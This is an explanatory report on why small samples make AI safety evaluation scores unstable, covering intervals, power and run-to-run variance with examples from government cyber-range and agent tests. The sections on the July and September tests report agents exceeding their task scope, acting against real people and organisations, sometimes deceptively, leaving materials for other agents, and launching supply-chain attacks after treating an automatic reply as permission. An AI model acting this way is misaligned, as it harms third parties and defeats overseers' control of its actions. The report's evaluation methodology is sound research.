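# Small samples and inconsistent results in AI safety evaluations

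## How a safety evaluation produces a score, and why few cases make it unstable

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves dangerously or could help someone who intends harm. Testers give the system prompts or tasks, judge its responses and report a number, often the share of harmful requests it carried out. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which generate text in reply to text, or agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser and work through a task in many steps. Developers publish results when they release a model. Government institutes and private testers also produce results, and regulators have begun to rely on them.

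Two competent teams can test the same model for the same risk and get different scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged current methods unreliable for measuring both what models can do and how they tend to behave. Part of the problem is that the tests are small. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a statistical method designed with evaluations of fewer than 20 data points in mind. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets that many teams reuse, and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, typically without stating how uncertain those rates were.

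### From a risk to a score

*AgentHarm* (2024) uses openly malicious requests to test the risk that an agent will help a criminal. It divides this risk into 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each category has ten base behaviours, 110 in all, which are varied to produce 440 tasks. The benchmark also includes synthetic tools for the agent to use. Each task is a *case*, meaning one prompt, scenario or task that testers put to the model.

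Next the testers run the model. A *run*, or attempt, is one execution of a case. The same case can end differently on different runs, so an agent that refuses a fraud task on Monday may accept it on Tuesday even though nothing has changed. This happens because a generative model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each input, and every response is a random draw from it (Dobriban, 2025, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*).

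A *grader*, which can be a person, a program or a language model, then decides what happened. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), which used AgentHarm, describes the procedure. Each task comes with a rubric, a written list of what counts as carrying the task out. After the run, a second language model (GPT-4o by default) reads the task, the rubric and the agent's output and returns a harm score between 0 and 1, with partial credit allowed. A separate judge reads every message of the run to mark whether the agent refused, because an agent may refuse only after using a tool or two.

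The last step is to average the results. In the simplest case, each run counts as safe or unsafe, and the *failure rate* is the share of runs that were unsafe. With partial credit, agents that behave differently can get the same average. An agent that does half of every task and an agent that completes five tasks out of ten and refuses the rest both average 0.5, though few people would call them equally dangerous.

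These choices make up the *protocol*: the cases, the prompts, the model's settings and tools, the time limits, the number of runs and the grading rules. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Twenty cases and a true rate of 10%

Suppose that a model's true failure rate on fraud is 10%. Over an endless supply of fraud cases, it would misbehave in one run out of ten. Two teams each draw 20 cases from that supply, run each case once and grade without error. On average a team will see two failures, but any particular team may see more or fewer:

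| Failures in 20 cases | Reported failure rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12% |
| 1 | 5% | 27% |
| 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 3 | 15% | 19% |
| 4 or more | 20% or higher | 13% |

So one team in eight reports no failures, and slightly more than one in eight reports that the model fails at least a fifth of the time. The two teams' scores will differ by 10 points or more in about 42% of such pairs, even though neither team has made a mistake.

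The problem gets worse when one team tests many risks, as most do. Suppose a team tests ten risks with 20 cases each, and the true failure rate is 10% for every risk. The chance that at least one risk shows no failures is 73%, and the chance that at least one shows a failure rate of 20% or more is 76%. Both happen together more than half the time. The team would then publish a table in which the model looks perfectly safe on harassment, for example, and alarming on cybercrime. Readers would naturally look for a reason, although the difference is due entirely to chance.

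The *standard error* measures this noise. Suppose each case scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the true failure rate is p, the variance of each score is p(1−p), and the variance of an average over n independent cases is p(1−p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that, √(p(1−p)/n), which is the typical distance between a reported rate and the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged AI researchers to report it beside every score, as researchers in other sciences do. At a true rate of 10%, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points for 20 cases, 3.4 for 80 and 1.7 for 320. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many cases, and reducing it from 6.7 points to 1.7 takes sixteen times as many.

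A *95% interval* is a range made by a method that, over many repetitions, covers the true value about 95% of the time. The usual formula is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For two failures in 20 cases, this gives 10% plus or minus 13 points, or −3% to 23%. A failure rate can't be negative, so the formula is flawed at such small counts and others do better, but the width is about right. The width matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a rule that treats a model as worrying if it scores above 25% on a test of dangerous capabilities, and point out that nobody would think 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. With 20 cases, the score moves in steps of five points, so a single run can move a model across the threshold.

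The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and often they are not. AgentHarm's 440 tasks come from 110 base behaviours, an average of four per behaviour, and a model that complies with one version will tend to comply with the others. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1+(m−1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If ρ were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the 440 tasks would give only as much information as 176 independent ones. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also has related cases. It draws its 150 cases from 97 source tasks and runs each agent once per case. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the uncorrected formula understated standard errors by a factor of three.

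Small samples also make it hard to detect improvement. *Power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Suppose a developer retrains a model and halves its failure rate, from 10% to 5%. A team that draws separate cases for each version needs about 430 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. With 20 cases per version, the chance is below 10%. Detecting changes in rarer failures takes far more cases. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the power of eight published test suites to detect a halving from 1% to 0.5%. The highest was 59%, for a suite with 2,100 items. The widely used AdvBench, with 520 items, had 23%. Reaching 80% power would have required about 3,700 prompts per model. Kaur assumed the failure rates instead of measuring them,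 so these figures describe the designs of the suites and not any actual model.

A small test can still be useful, but the value of finding no failures depends on how common the failure would be if the model had it. If the true failure rate is 10%, 29 independent cases are enough to bring the chance of seeing no failure below 5%. At 1% it takes 299 cases, by Kaur's calculation, and at 0.1% nearly 3,000. A few dozen cases can therefore catch a model that misbehaves often, but they provide almost no evidence about a failure that occurs once in a thousand requests, and the most serious risks may well be that rare.

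### Why testers do not simply use more cases

The most obvious reason evaluations use few cases is expense. An agent may work for hours on one task and use a lot of computing power, and Luettgau and colleagues note that solving a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of US dollars. At $300 a run, testing one model for one risk would cost $6,000 with 20 cases and $96,000 with 320.

Experts are also scarce. Writing a question about handling a pathogen takes a biologist, and so does judging whether the answer would really help. Language models can do much of the grading, but people still have to do some of the work. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, defines a rubric as something that testers develop with domain experts, and advises testers to check an automated grader against human judgements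 on a representative sample.

Some test questions, such as detailed ones about weapons, are too hazardous to share freely, and commercial providers filter requests that look dangerous. According to Kaur, SafetyBench has a Chinese subset that leaves out items with highly sensitive keywords and is cut to 300 questions in each of seven categories, to cope with providers' filters and request limits. Benchmark makers also keep some items private because a model trained on them may score differently on them than on new ones. AgentHarm keeps 30% of its behaviours private, which leaves outside teams with fewer to test.

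Testers have little time, especially when they get access to a finished model shortly before its launch. In that time they have to test for every risk and make the repairs that evaluation software often needs. NAAIMES recommends that testers write and approve their experiments, and even draft their reports, before they connect to the model.

Good practice leaves fewer cases for the final score. Testers often need to adjust prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do, which is called *elicitation*. If they tune on the same cases that they report, the tuning will inflate the score. For capability tests, NAAIMES therefore suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping only 20–30% for the final score. It calls this a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of items has more leeway. But a team with only 100 hard-to-obtain cases may report results on 25 of them.

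### Five sources of disagreement

Luck was the only difference between the two imaginary teams. Real teams also differ in other ways, and five sources account for most of the disagreement between evaluations of the same model.

1. The choice of cases. One team's 20 fraud cases may happen to be more tempting than the other's. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that this matters even for models that answer every question the same way each time: if one gets 50 of 100 questions right and another 52, the gap is well within what a different draw of 100 questions could produce. Whether to count it as error depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and only a claim about the wider population has to allow for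 the draw. Safety claims nearly always concern the wider population.

2. Randomness between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each prompt 20 times under varying random seeds and temperatures (temperature is the setting that controls how random the output is). A single run agreed with the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts, and would have misclassified the rest. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully cure this, according to NAAIMES, because the way providers batch requests can still alter an answer. A handful of repeats can also hide a problem. With three runs per prompt, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found models that looked broadly safe and much alike; a prompt that triggers a failure 10% of the time will produce none in three independent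 runs on 73% of occasions.

3. The set-up: prompt wording, tools, time limits, and the service through which testers reach the model. NAAIMES warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save memory. Set-up effects are easy to mistake for randomness. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variation in scores into the difficulty of the item, the wording of the prompt and run-to-run randomness, but used only one run per item and wording, so any leftover randomness stayed mixed in with the effect of wording.

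4. Grading. In a trial benchmark on adolescent mental health, Yu and colleagues compared a language-model grader with an expert on 30 responses, and the two agreed exactly on 77%. They disagreed mostly where the expert read a meaning beyond the explicit words. The check is itself a small sample, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 points either way.

5. Rules of analysis. Imagine that every case has a 10% chance of failure on each run, and that a team runs each case five times. If it averages all runs, it reports 10%. If it counts a case as failed when any run fails, it reports about 41%, and if it goes by the majority of the five, about 1%. Kaur found a real instance of the ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt. Counted by prompt the rate is 1.2%; counted by response it could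 be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%, and the card does not give the figures to settle it.

More data reduces only the error from the choice of cases and from randomness between runs, and repeating the same cases reduces only the randomness. New cases reduce the disagreement caused by the choice of cases only if both teams draw from the same population, which they don't if they define fraud differently. Set-up, grading and rules of analysis shift the score by an amount that more testing doesn't change. If one team's grader catches every failure and the other's misses half, nobody would notice the difference at 20 cases each. At 2,000 cases, one team might report a failure rate of about 10% and the other about 5%. Each interval would extend roughly one point either way, so each team would have good statistical grounds for thinking the other wrong.

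## Small counts in the UK AI Security Institute's agent tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models, often before their release. It measures their hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

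In April 2026 the institute reported the first complete attack by any model. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. By May the institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later saved version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

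The testers ran each model ten times on a single case, so an interval around these scores covers only the randomness between runs, not how the models would do on other networks.

### What a single success proves

Unless the grading was wrong, one complete attack shows that a model can carry out that attack, however often it fails later. But the result holds only for the conditions of the test. AISI directed the agent to attack, gave it access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The network had no active defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, and declines to say whether it could attack a well-defended one.

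Failures prove much less about a model's ability than successes do. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, never finished the attack in ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten runs about 11% of the time, so Opus 4.6 may have been able to finish it too. Several older models had only five runs at the full token budget, and a model with a 20% success rate would fail all five about a third of the time. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack in the institute's runs, but it may not have been the first model capable of it.

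The success rate remains very uncertain. The 95% interval is 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 runs and 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, using a method explained in the next pages. The rate also depends on the token budget, since performance was still improving when the runs hit the limit of 100 million tokens.

The institute also reports how many of the 32 steps each model completed on average, which uses more of the data than counting complete attacks. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. But ten runs of 32 steps still provide only ten independent observations, not 320, because an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps.

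### Comparing three successes with six

The newer checkpoint succeeded twice as often as the older one, but a difference this large could also arise by chance. Fisher's exact test, which works for samples of any size, measures how likely that is. If the two checkpoints were equally good at hacking, the nine successes would be equally likely to fall in any nine of the 20 runs. There are 167,960 ways to place them, and 62,120 of these give a split at least as uneven as three and six. The p-value is therefore 0.37, meaning that equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time.

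A p-value of 0.37 is weak evidence that the checkpoints differ, but not evidence that they are the same. The observed gap is 30 percentage points, and an interval for the gap, built from the checkpoints' separate intervals, runs from −12 to +60. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all success rates as equally likely gives a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint is better. That might well be enough for someone deciding whether to tighten security, but a researcher who wants to claim an improvement would want more runs.

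Ten runs of each checkpoint were too few to reliably detect a difference between them. If the true success rates were exactly 30% and 60%, Fisher's test at the 5% threshold would detect the difference about one time in eight. The institute would have needed more than 40 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting it. If one checkpoint succeeds in three of its ten runs, the other must succeed in at least nine for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

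Other evidence does point towards an improvement. The institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. AISI reports that the April checkpoint never completed it, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. This is again a first success, so it is a new result on that range whatever the exact success rate. As with Opus 4.6 on the other range, it is uncertain whether the older checkpoint could have succeeded with more attempts.

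Equal scores can also mislead. GPT-5.5 and the older Mythos Preview both finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, but the interval for the difference between their success rates extends about 36 percentage points in either direction, so one could be far better than the other.

### Intervals that work for ten runs

The usual formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a range of 2% to 58% for 3 successes in 10. The upper end is reasonable, but the lower end is too low, because a model with a true success rate of 2% would have less than a one in a thousand chance of succeeding three or more times in ten runs. The formula goes wrong because it computes the standard error from the observed rate of 30% and uses it at every other rate, even though scores would vary much less at a true rate of 2%.

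The formula fails when every run ends the same way. In December 2026 the institute published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. For 12 out of 12, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the estimated success rate is 100% with no margin of error.

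Three better methods are easy to compute. The *Wilson interval* keeps the idea of 1.96 standard errors but recalculates the standard error for each candidate rate. It includes every rate p for which the observed rate p̂ satisfies

(p̂ − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1−p)/n.

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the observed rate is 30%. At a candidate rate of 60%, the standard error is 15.5 points, so the observed rate is 1.94 standard errors away and 60% is just inside the interval. Solving the inequality for both ends gives an interval of 11% to 60%.

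The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, also called the exact interval, works directly from the probability of each count. Its lower end is 7%, the rate at which three or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper end is 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would have that probability. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, but the interval is wider as a result.

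The *Beta interval* is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, a distribution of what the tester believes before the test. With a flat prior, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1+s, 1+f), which for this result is Beta(4, 8). Its middle 95% runs from 11% to 61%. If the prior is reasonable, the tester can say there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in this range. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't justify that statement.

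Many researchers instead use the *bootstrap*. They randomly draw ten results, with replacement, from the ten observed, repeat this thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the samples' averages. If all ten observed results are failures, every new sample contains only failures.

| Method | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% | 100% to 100% |
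| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 60% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% | 76% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% | 74% to 100% |
| Beta, flat prior | 0.2% to 28% | 11% to 61% | 75% to 99.8% |

The bootstrap's answer for 3 of 10 includes a success rate of zero, which three successes have already ruled out.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked such methods by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 100%, generated 200 artificial data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and repeated this five times. They then counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the usual formula's 95% intervals did so 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same set-up with 10 questions gives about 77%. The bootstrap was also badly calibrated, while the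 Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their stated coverage. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these two and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval unnecessarily wide.

The comparison slightly favours the Beta interval because the simulated rates were drawn from the flat prior it assumes. This guaranteed that its average coverage would be right, an advantage the Wilson interval did not have. The averages also make the usual formula look more reliable than a safety tester should assume, since they include the middling rates at which it does best. At a true failure rate of 10%, its 95% interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time with 10 runs and 88% with 20. Most of the misses occur in tests that find no failures.

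Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that came in groups, such as several about the same text, with some groups harder than others. When there was little data, the correction Miller recommends for related questions still gave intervals with the wrong coverage.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran separate simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and likewise warns against the bootstrap. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package that picks a method to suit the sample size and score type, favoring intervals that cover slightly more than 95% over ones that cover less. The package reports no statistics below 15 items. Arawjo chose that minimum partly because, in the simulations, holding false alarms to the intended rate without losing power was hardest at about that size.

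Under this rule, evalstats would report nothing for any of the institute's ten-run results. That seems too strict for a single success rate, since Bowyer and colleagues found dependable intervals even for very small samples. Readers will see "3 of 10" anyway, and without an interval they are likely to take 30% too literally. The minimum makes more sense for comparisons, where the test of three successes against six shows how little ten runs can reveal about a difference.

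Small counts can settle a comparison when the difference is large. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs (an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth), and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, Fisher's test against GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would give a p-value of 0.01. The weakness of the result is that the test was easier than the institute had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a misconfigured router that let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

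### Ten runs out of 122

Safety testers also look for actions that a model should never take, which are usually rarer than successful hacks. In July 2026 the institute found some by accident while comparing two cyber ranges using seven models. It had left the agents connected to the live internet so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations, sometimes through deception. The institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. It found no resulting harm.

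The agents failed in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. The rate counts runs because the run is the unit that the testers repeated. Dividing all 19 failing actions by 122 would give 16%, but an agent that takes one such action may take several more within the hour, and each adds little information about how often agents start taking them.

Even this figure averages over seven quite different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. A reader might conclude that Mythos 5 was more than eight times as dangerous, but the comparison needs the number of runs that each model had. Mythos 5 had 43 and Sol had 35. Sol's two actions happened in a single run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions belong to Mythos 5:

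| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

Fisher's test for 9 of 43 against 1 of 35 gives a p-value of 0.02, which would normally count as good evidence of a difference. But the test assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent posted public messages for others working on the same challenge, explaining how to reuse accounts and materials it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity.

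Suppose that five of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of what an earlier agent had left online. The comparison would then be 4 of 43 against 1 of 35, and the p-value would rise from 0.02 to 0.37. Five is a made-up number, and the real one may be smaller, but the p-value of 0.02 still makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The set-up also makes the rate hard to generalise. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. OpenAI also reports, in its account of the test, that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they might use the internet. The developers' misuse filters were also off. If one model received faulty prompts more often than another, the prompts would explain part of the difference between them. Mythos 5 is clearly capable of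 such behaviour, since it behaved this way nine times. How often it would do so in ordinary use is unknown, and AISI makes no estimate.

### When nothing goes wrong

The five other models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs. The *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate after a result like this. If n independent runs produce no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The limit comes from the chance of seeing no failures in n runs, which is (1−p)ⁿ if the true failure rate is p. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

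For 44 runs the limit is about 7%. (The table's 8% is higher because its Wilson interval is two-sided.) The limit describes the five models as a group, though, and each had fewer than nine runs on average. The rule is a little rough for so few runs, but an exact calculation gives a limit of 28% for nine clean runs. That is higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5, so nobody could conclude from this test that any one of the five is safer.

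A model that completes 100 runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 3%. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 if one run fails. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy task took more than 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs of one model on this one task would cost about half a million dollars.

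The institute has since released optstop, a tool that it says continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Testers can then skip runs that would add little and use them on the uncertain cases instead. But the tool can't reduce the number of failure-free runs needed to rule out a rare failure. For example, 200 runs without a failure are too few to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

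Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe another approach, for models that answer huge numbers of queries. For each test query, they estimate the probability, however tiny, that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour, rather than waiting for a failure to happen. They then study the queries with the highest probabilities. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in a million, the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 100,000, and the worst of 10,000 has 1 in 10,000. If the pattern holds, the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The actual method fits a curve from the statistics of extreme values. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

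The method gets more information from each query than a pass-or-fail record does, but it requires more assumptions. The test queries must resemble those users will send later, which may not be true when attackers search for weak spots. The pattern among the worst queries must also continue beyond the range anyone has checked, and a new kind of query could break it. Finally, the tester must be able to estimate very small probabilities. For a short, specific answer, the tester can calculate them from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. But an agent that works for 15 hours can misbehave in a great many ways, and estimating the probability for even one task could take thousands of runs. The rule of three is therefore still the realistic guide for tests like the institute's.

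### Two OpenAI models and two opposite rankings

In September 2026 the institute tested for behaviour like July's, this time in a simulation that touched no real systems. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people rely on. The targets were outside the scope of the agents' task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

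The article doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't tell how much of the difference might be due to chance. If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. This is inferred from rounding, and the true number could be different. With 48 runs each, the Wilson intervals would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, and Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.006, making chance a poor explanation. Sol and GPT-5.5 would be much harder to tell apart, since 3 of 48 against 0 of 48 gives a p-value of 0.24.

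If the models had different numbers of runs, the evidence could be much weaker. The smallest counts that fit each percentage are 7 of 24 for Astra and 1 of 16 for Sol, which give a p-value of 0.11. Readers therefore need the counts as well as the percentages to tell whether the evidence is strong or weak. These calculations also assume that the runs are independent. If the institute ran a few scenarios many times each, the evidence for a general difference between the models would be weaker than these p-values indicate.

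OpenAI's own testing ranked the two models the other way round. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as reporting that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time. Sol's two results could easily both be right, because a model may often stray outside its task but seldom complete an attack there. Astra's results are harder to reconcile, because it never left its authorised target in OpenAI's test but completed attacks outside its scope in more than a quarter of runs in the other. The two tests may have encouraged out-of-scope attacks in different ways.

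The institute's automatic reply may have affected only Astra. According to Help Net Security, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and was automatically told to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automatic "no" might have led to fewer attacks by Astra without changing the number by the other two. The reply can't account for every attack, since Astra still completed a few after the institute rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. But the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% reflects the institute's choice of reply as well as the models' behaviour, and a p-value can't separate their effects.

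## Hacking tasks attempted ten times each

The UK institute's cyber ranges give a tester one or two very long cases. In 2025 NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, ran a joint exercise in which agents attempted each of 119 smaller hacking tasks ten times. The network ran the exercise, its third, to learn how to test agents, not to rank models. Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the full results in *International Joint Testing Exercise* in January 2026.

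Testers from the UK, the European Union and Australia ran two open models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. In each task, the agent had to find a "flag", a secret string of text hidden behind a security weakness. Forty tasks came from Cybench, a professional-level benchmark, and 79 from Intercode, an easier one. In the baseline test, the agents could run Bash commands and Python programs, used a temperature of 0.7 and had up to 2.5 million tokens per run. With ten attempts at each task, the two models made 2,380 baseline runs in total. The testers then changed the temperature, the token limit, the prompt or the tools, one at a time.

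Most of these changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, although Model E had hit the old limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs. Removing the Python tool restricted the agents only mildly, because Python was still installed and they learned to start it from Bash. Higher temperatures hurt Model E's performance but not Model F's, according to a hierarchical analysis described in the next section. (The report's closing summary mistakenly swaps the two models.) The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. In the baseline for the prompt tests, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode runs and 10.5% of Cybench runs, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%.

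### Why the second five runs added little

Seah and colleagues also found that the uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five runs and then levelled off, so ten runs were hardly better than five. This is surprising at first, because the agents were inconsistent. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks (57%) in some runs but not others, and Model E did the same on 39 (49%).

The explanation is that a score contains two kinds of variation. *Between-task variation* is how much success rates differ from task to task, and *within-task variation* is how much outcomes differ between runs of one task. If p is the probability that a model solves a given task, the within-task variance is the average of p(1−p) over all tasks, and the between-task variance is the variance of p itself. If testers draw n tasks at random and run each one K times, then

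variance of the average = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (nK).

Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both.

Suppose an evaluation has 40 tasks, a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.06. A model would produce these values if it always solved 18% of tasks, never solved 58%, and solved the other 24% half the time. With one run per task, the variance of the average is 0.15/40 + 0.06/40 = 0.00525, so the standard error is 7.2 percentage points, the square root of the variance. Five runs per task reduce it to 6.4 points and ten runs to 6.2, and no number of runs would bring it below 6.1. But running 80 tasks once each reduces it to 5.1 points, with a fifth as many runs as running 40 tasks ten times each.

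The formula also accounts for the levelling-off on Intercode, as long as the uncertainty includes the choice of tasks. Repeated runs would help most if Model F had succeeded in exactly five of ten runs on each of its 45 inconsistent tasks. In that case, given the model's average success rate, the standard error over the 79 tasks would be about 5.6 points with one run per task, 3.9 with five and 3.6 with ten. Even then, the second five runs would reduce the standard error by only 0.3 points.

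How much repeats help depends on the agent and the benchmark. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. The model fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, so within-task variation made up only about 7% of the variance of a single run. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) puts the share at 34% for a small coding agent, which solved 10 of 128 tasks in all eight runs and 83 in none. The published figures in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) imply a share of about half for one of the agents tested on 500 software-repair tasks. Running every task a second time would therefore cut the variance of the score by roughly 4%, 17% and 25% respectively. Miller suggests choosing K, the number of runs per task, so that the within-task variance divided by K is much smaller than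 the between-task variance. Testers can estimate both variances from a few repeats of each task.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the randomness between runs. If a model answers true-or-false questions correctly with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the between-task variance is 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-task variance falls to zero, but the between-task variance rises to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, and the part that repeats can't reduce has tripled. Lowering the temperature can also change the behaviour that the tester wants to measure. One of the agents in the software-repair study solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, and its results still varied from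 run to run.

Repeating a task can't correct faults in it either. Both models failed Intercode's task 7 in all ten runs, possibly because of a fault rather than a lack of skill. In the run that the testers examined, the agent tried to download a file and couldn't reach the website, although the file opened normally in a web browser. The instructions for task 79 named a file "encrypt.txt" that was actually called "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four of ten failed attempts to that mistake. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Some of these tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults don't explain every failure, but the success rates may be too low. If a task fails in all ten runs, a transcript is worth reading before the task is run again.

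### Scores for one benchmark and for tasks like it

The standard error of 6.2 points applies to claims about hacking tasks like these 40. For a claim about exactly these 40, the first term of the formula disappears, leaving only the within-task variance divided by nK. NIST, in the report on statistical models that it numbered AI 800-3 and released in February 2026, calls the narrower measure *benchmark accuracy* and the wider one *generalized accuracy*. The estimates may be nearly identical, but they need different intervals:

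| Design | Total runs | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 1 run each | 40 | 3.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 40 tasks, 5 runs each | 200 | 1.7 points | 6.4 points |
| 40 tasks, 10 runs each | 400 | 1.2 points | 6.2 points |
| 80 tasks, 1 run each | 80 | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 400 | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |

The levelling-off appears only in the last column. The second five runs help a tester who cares about a fixed list of tasks, such as a set of specific attacks on a specific system, but they add very little support for claims about the wider population.

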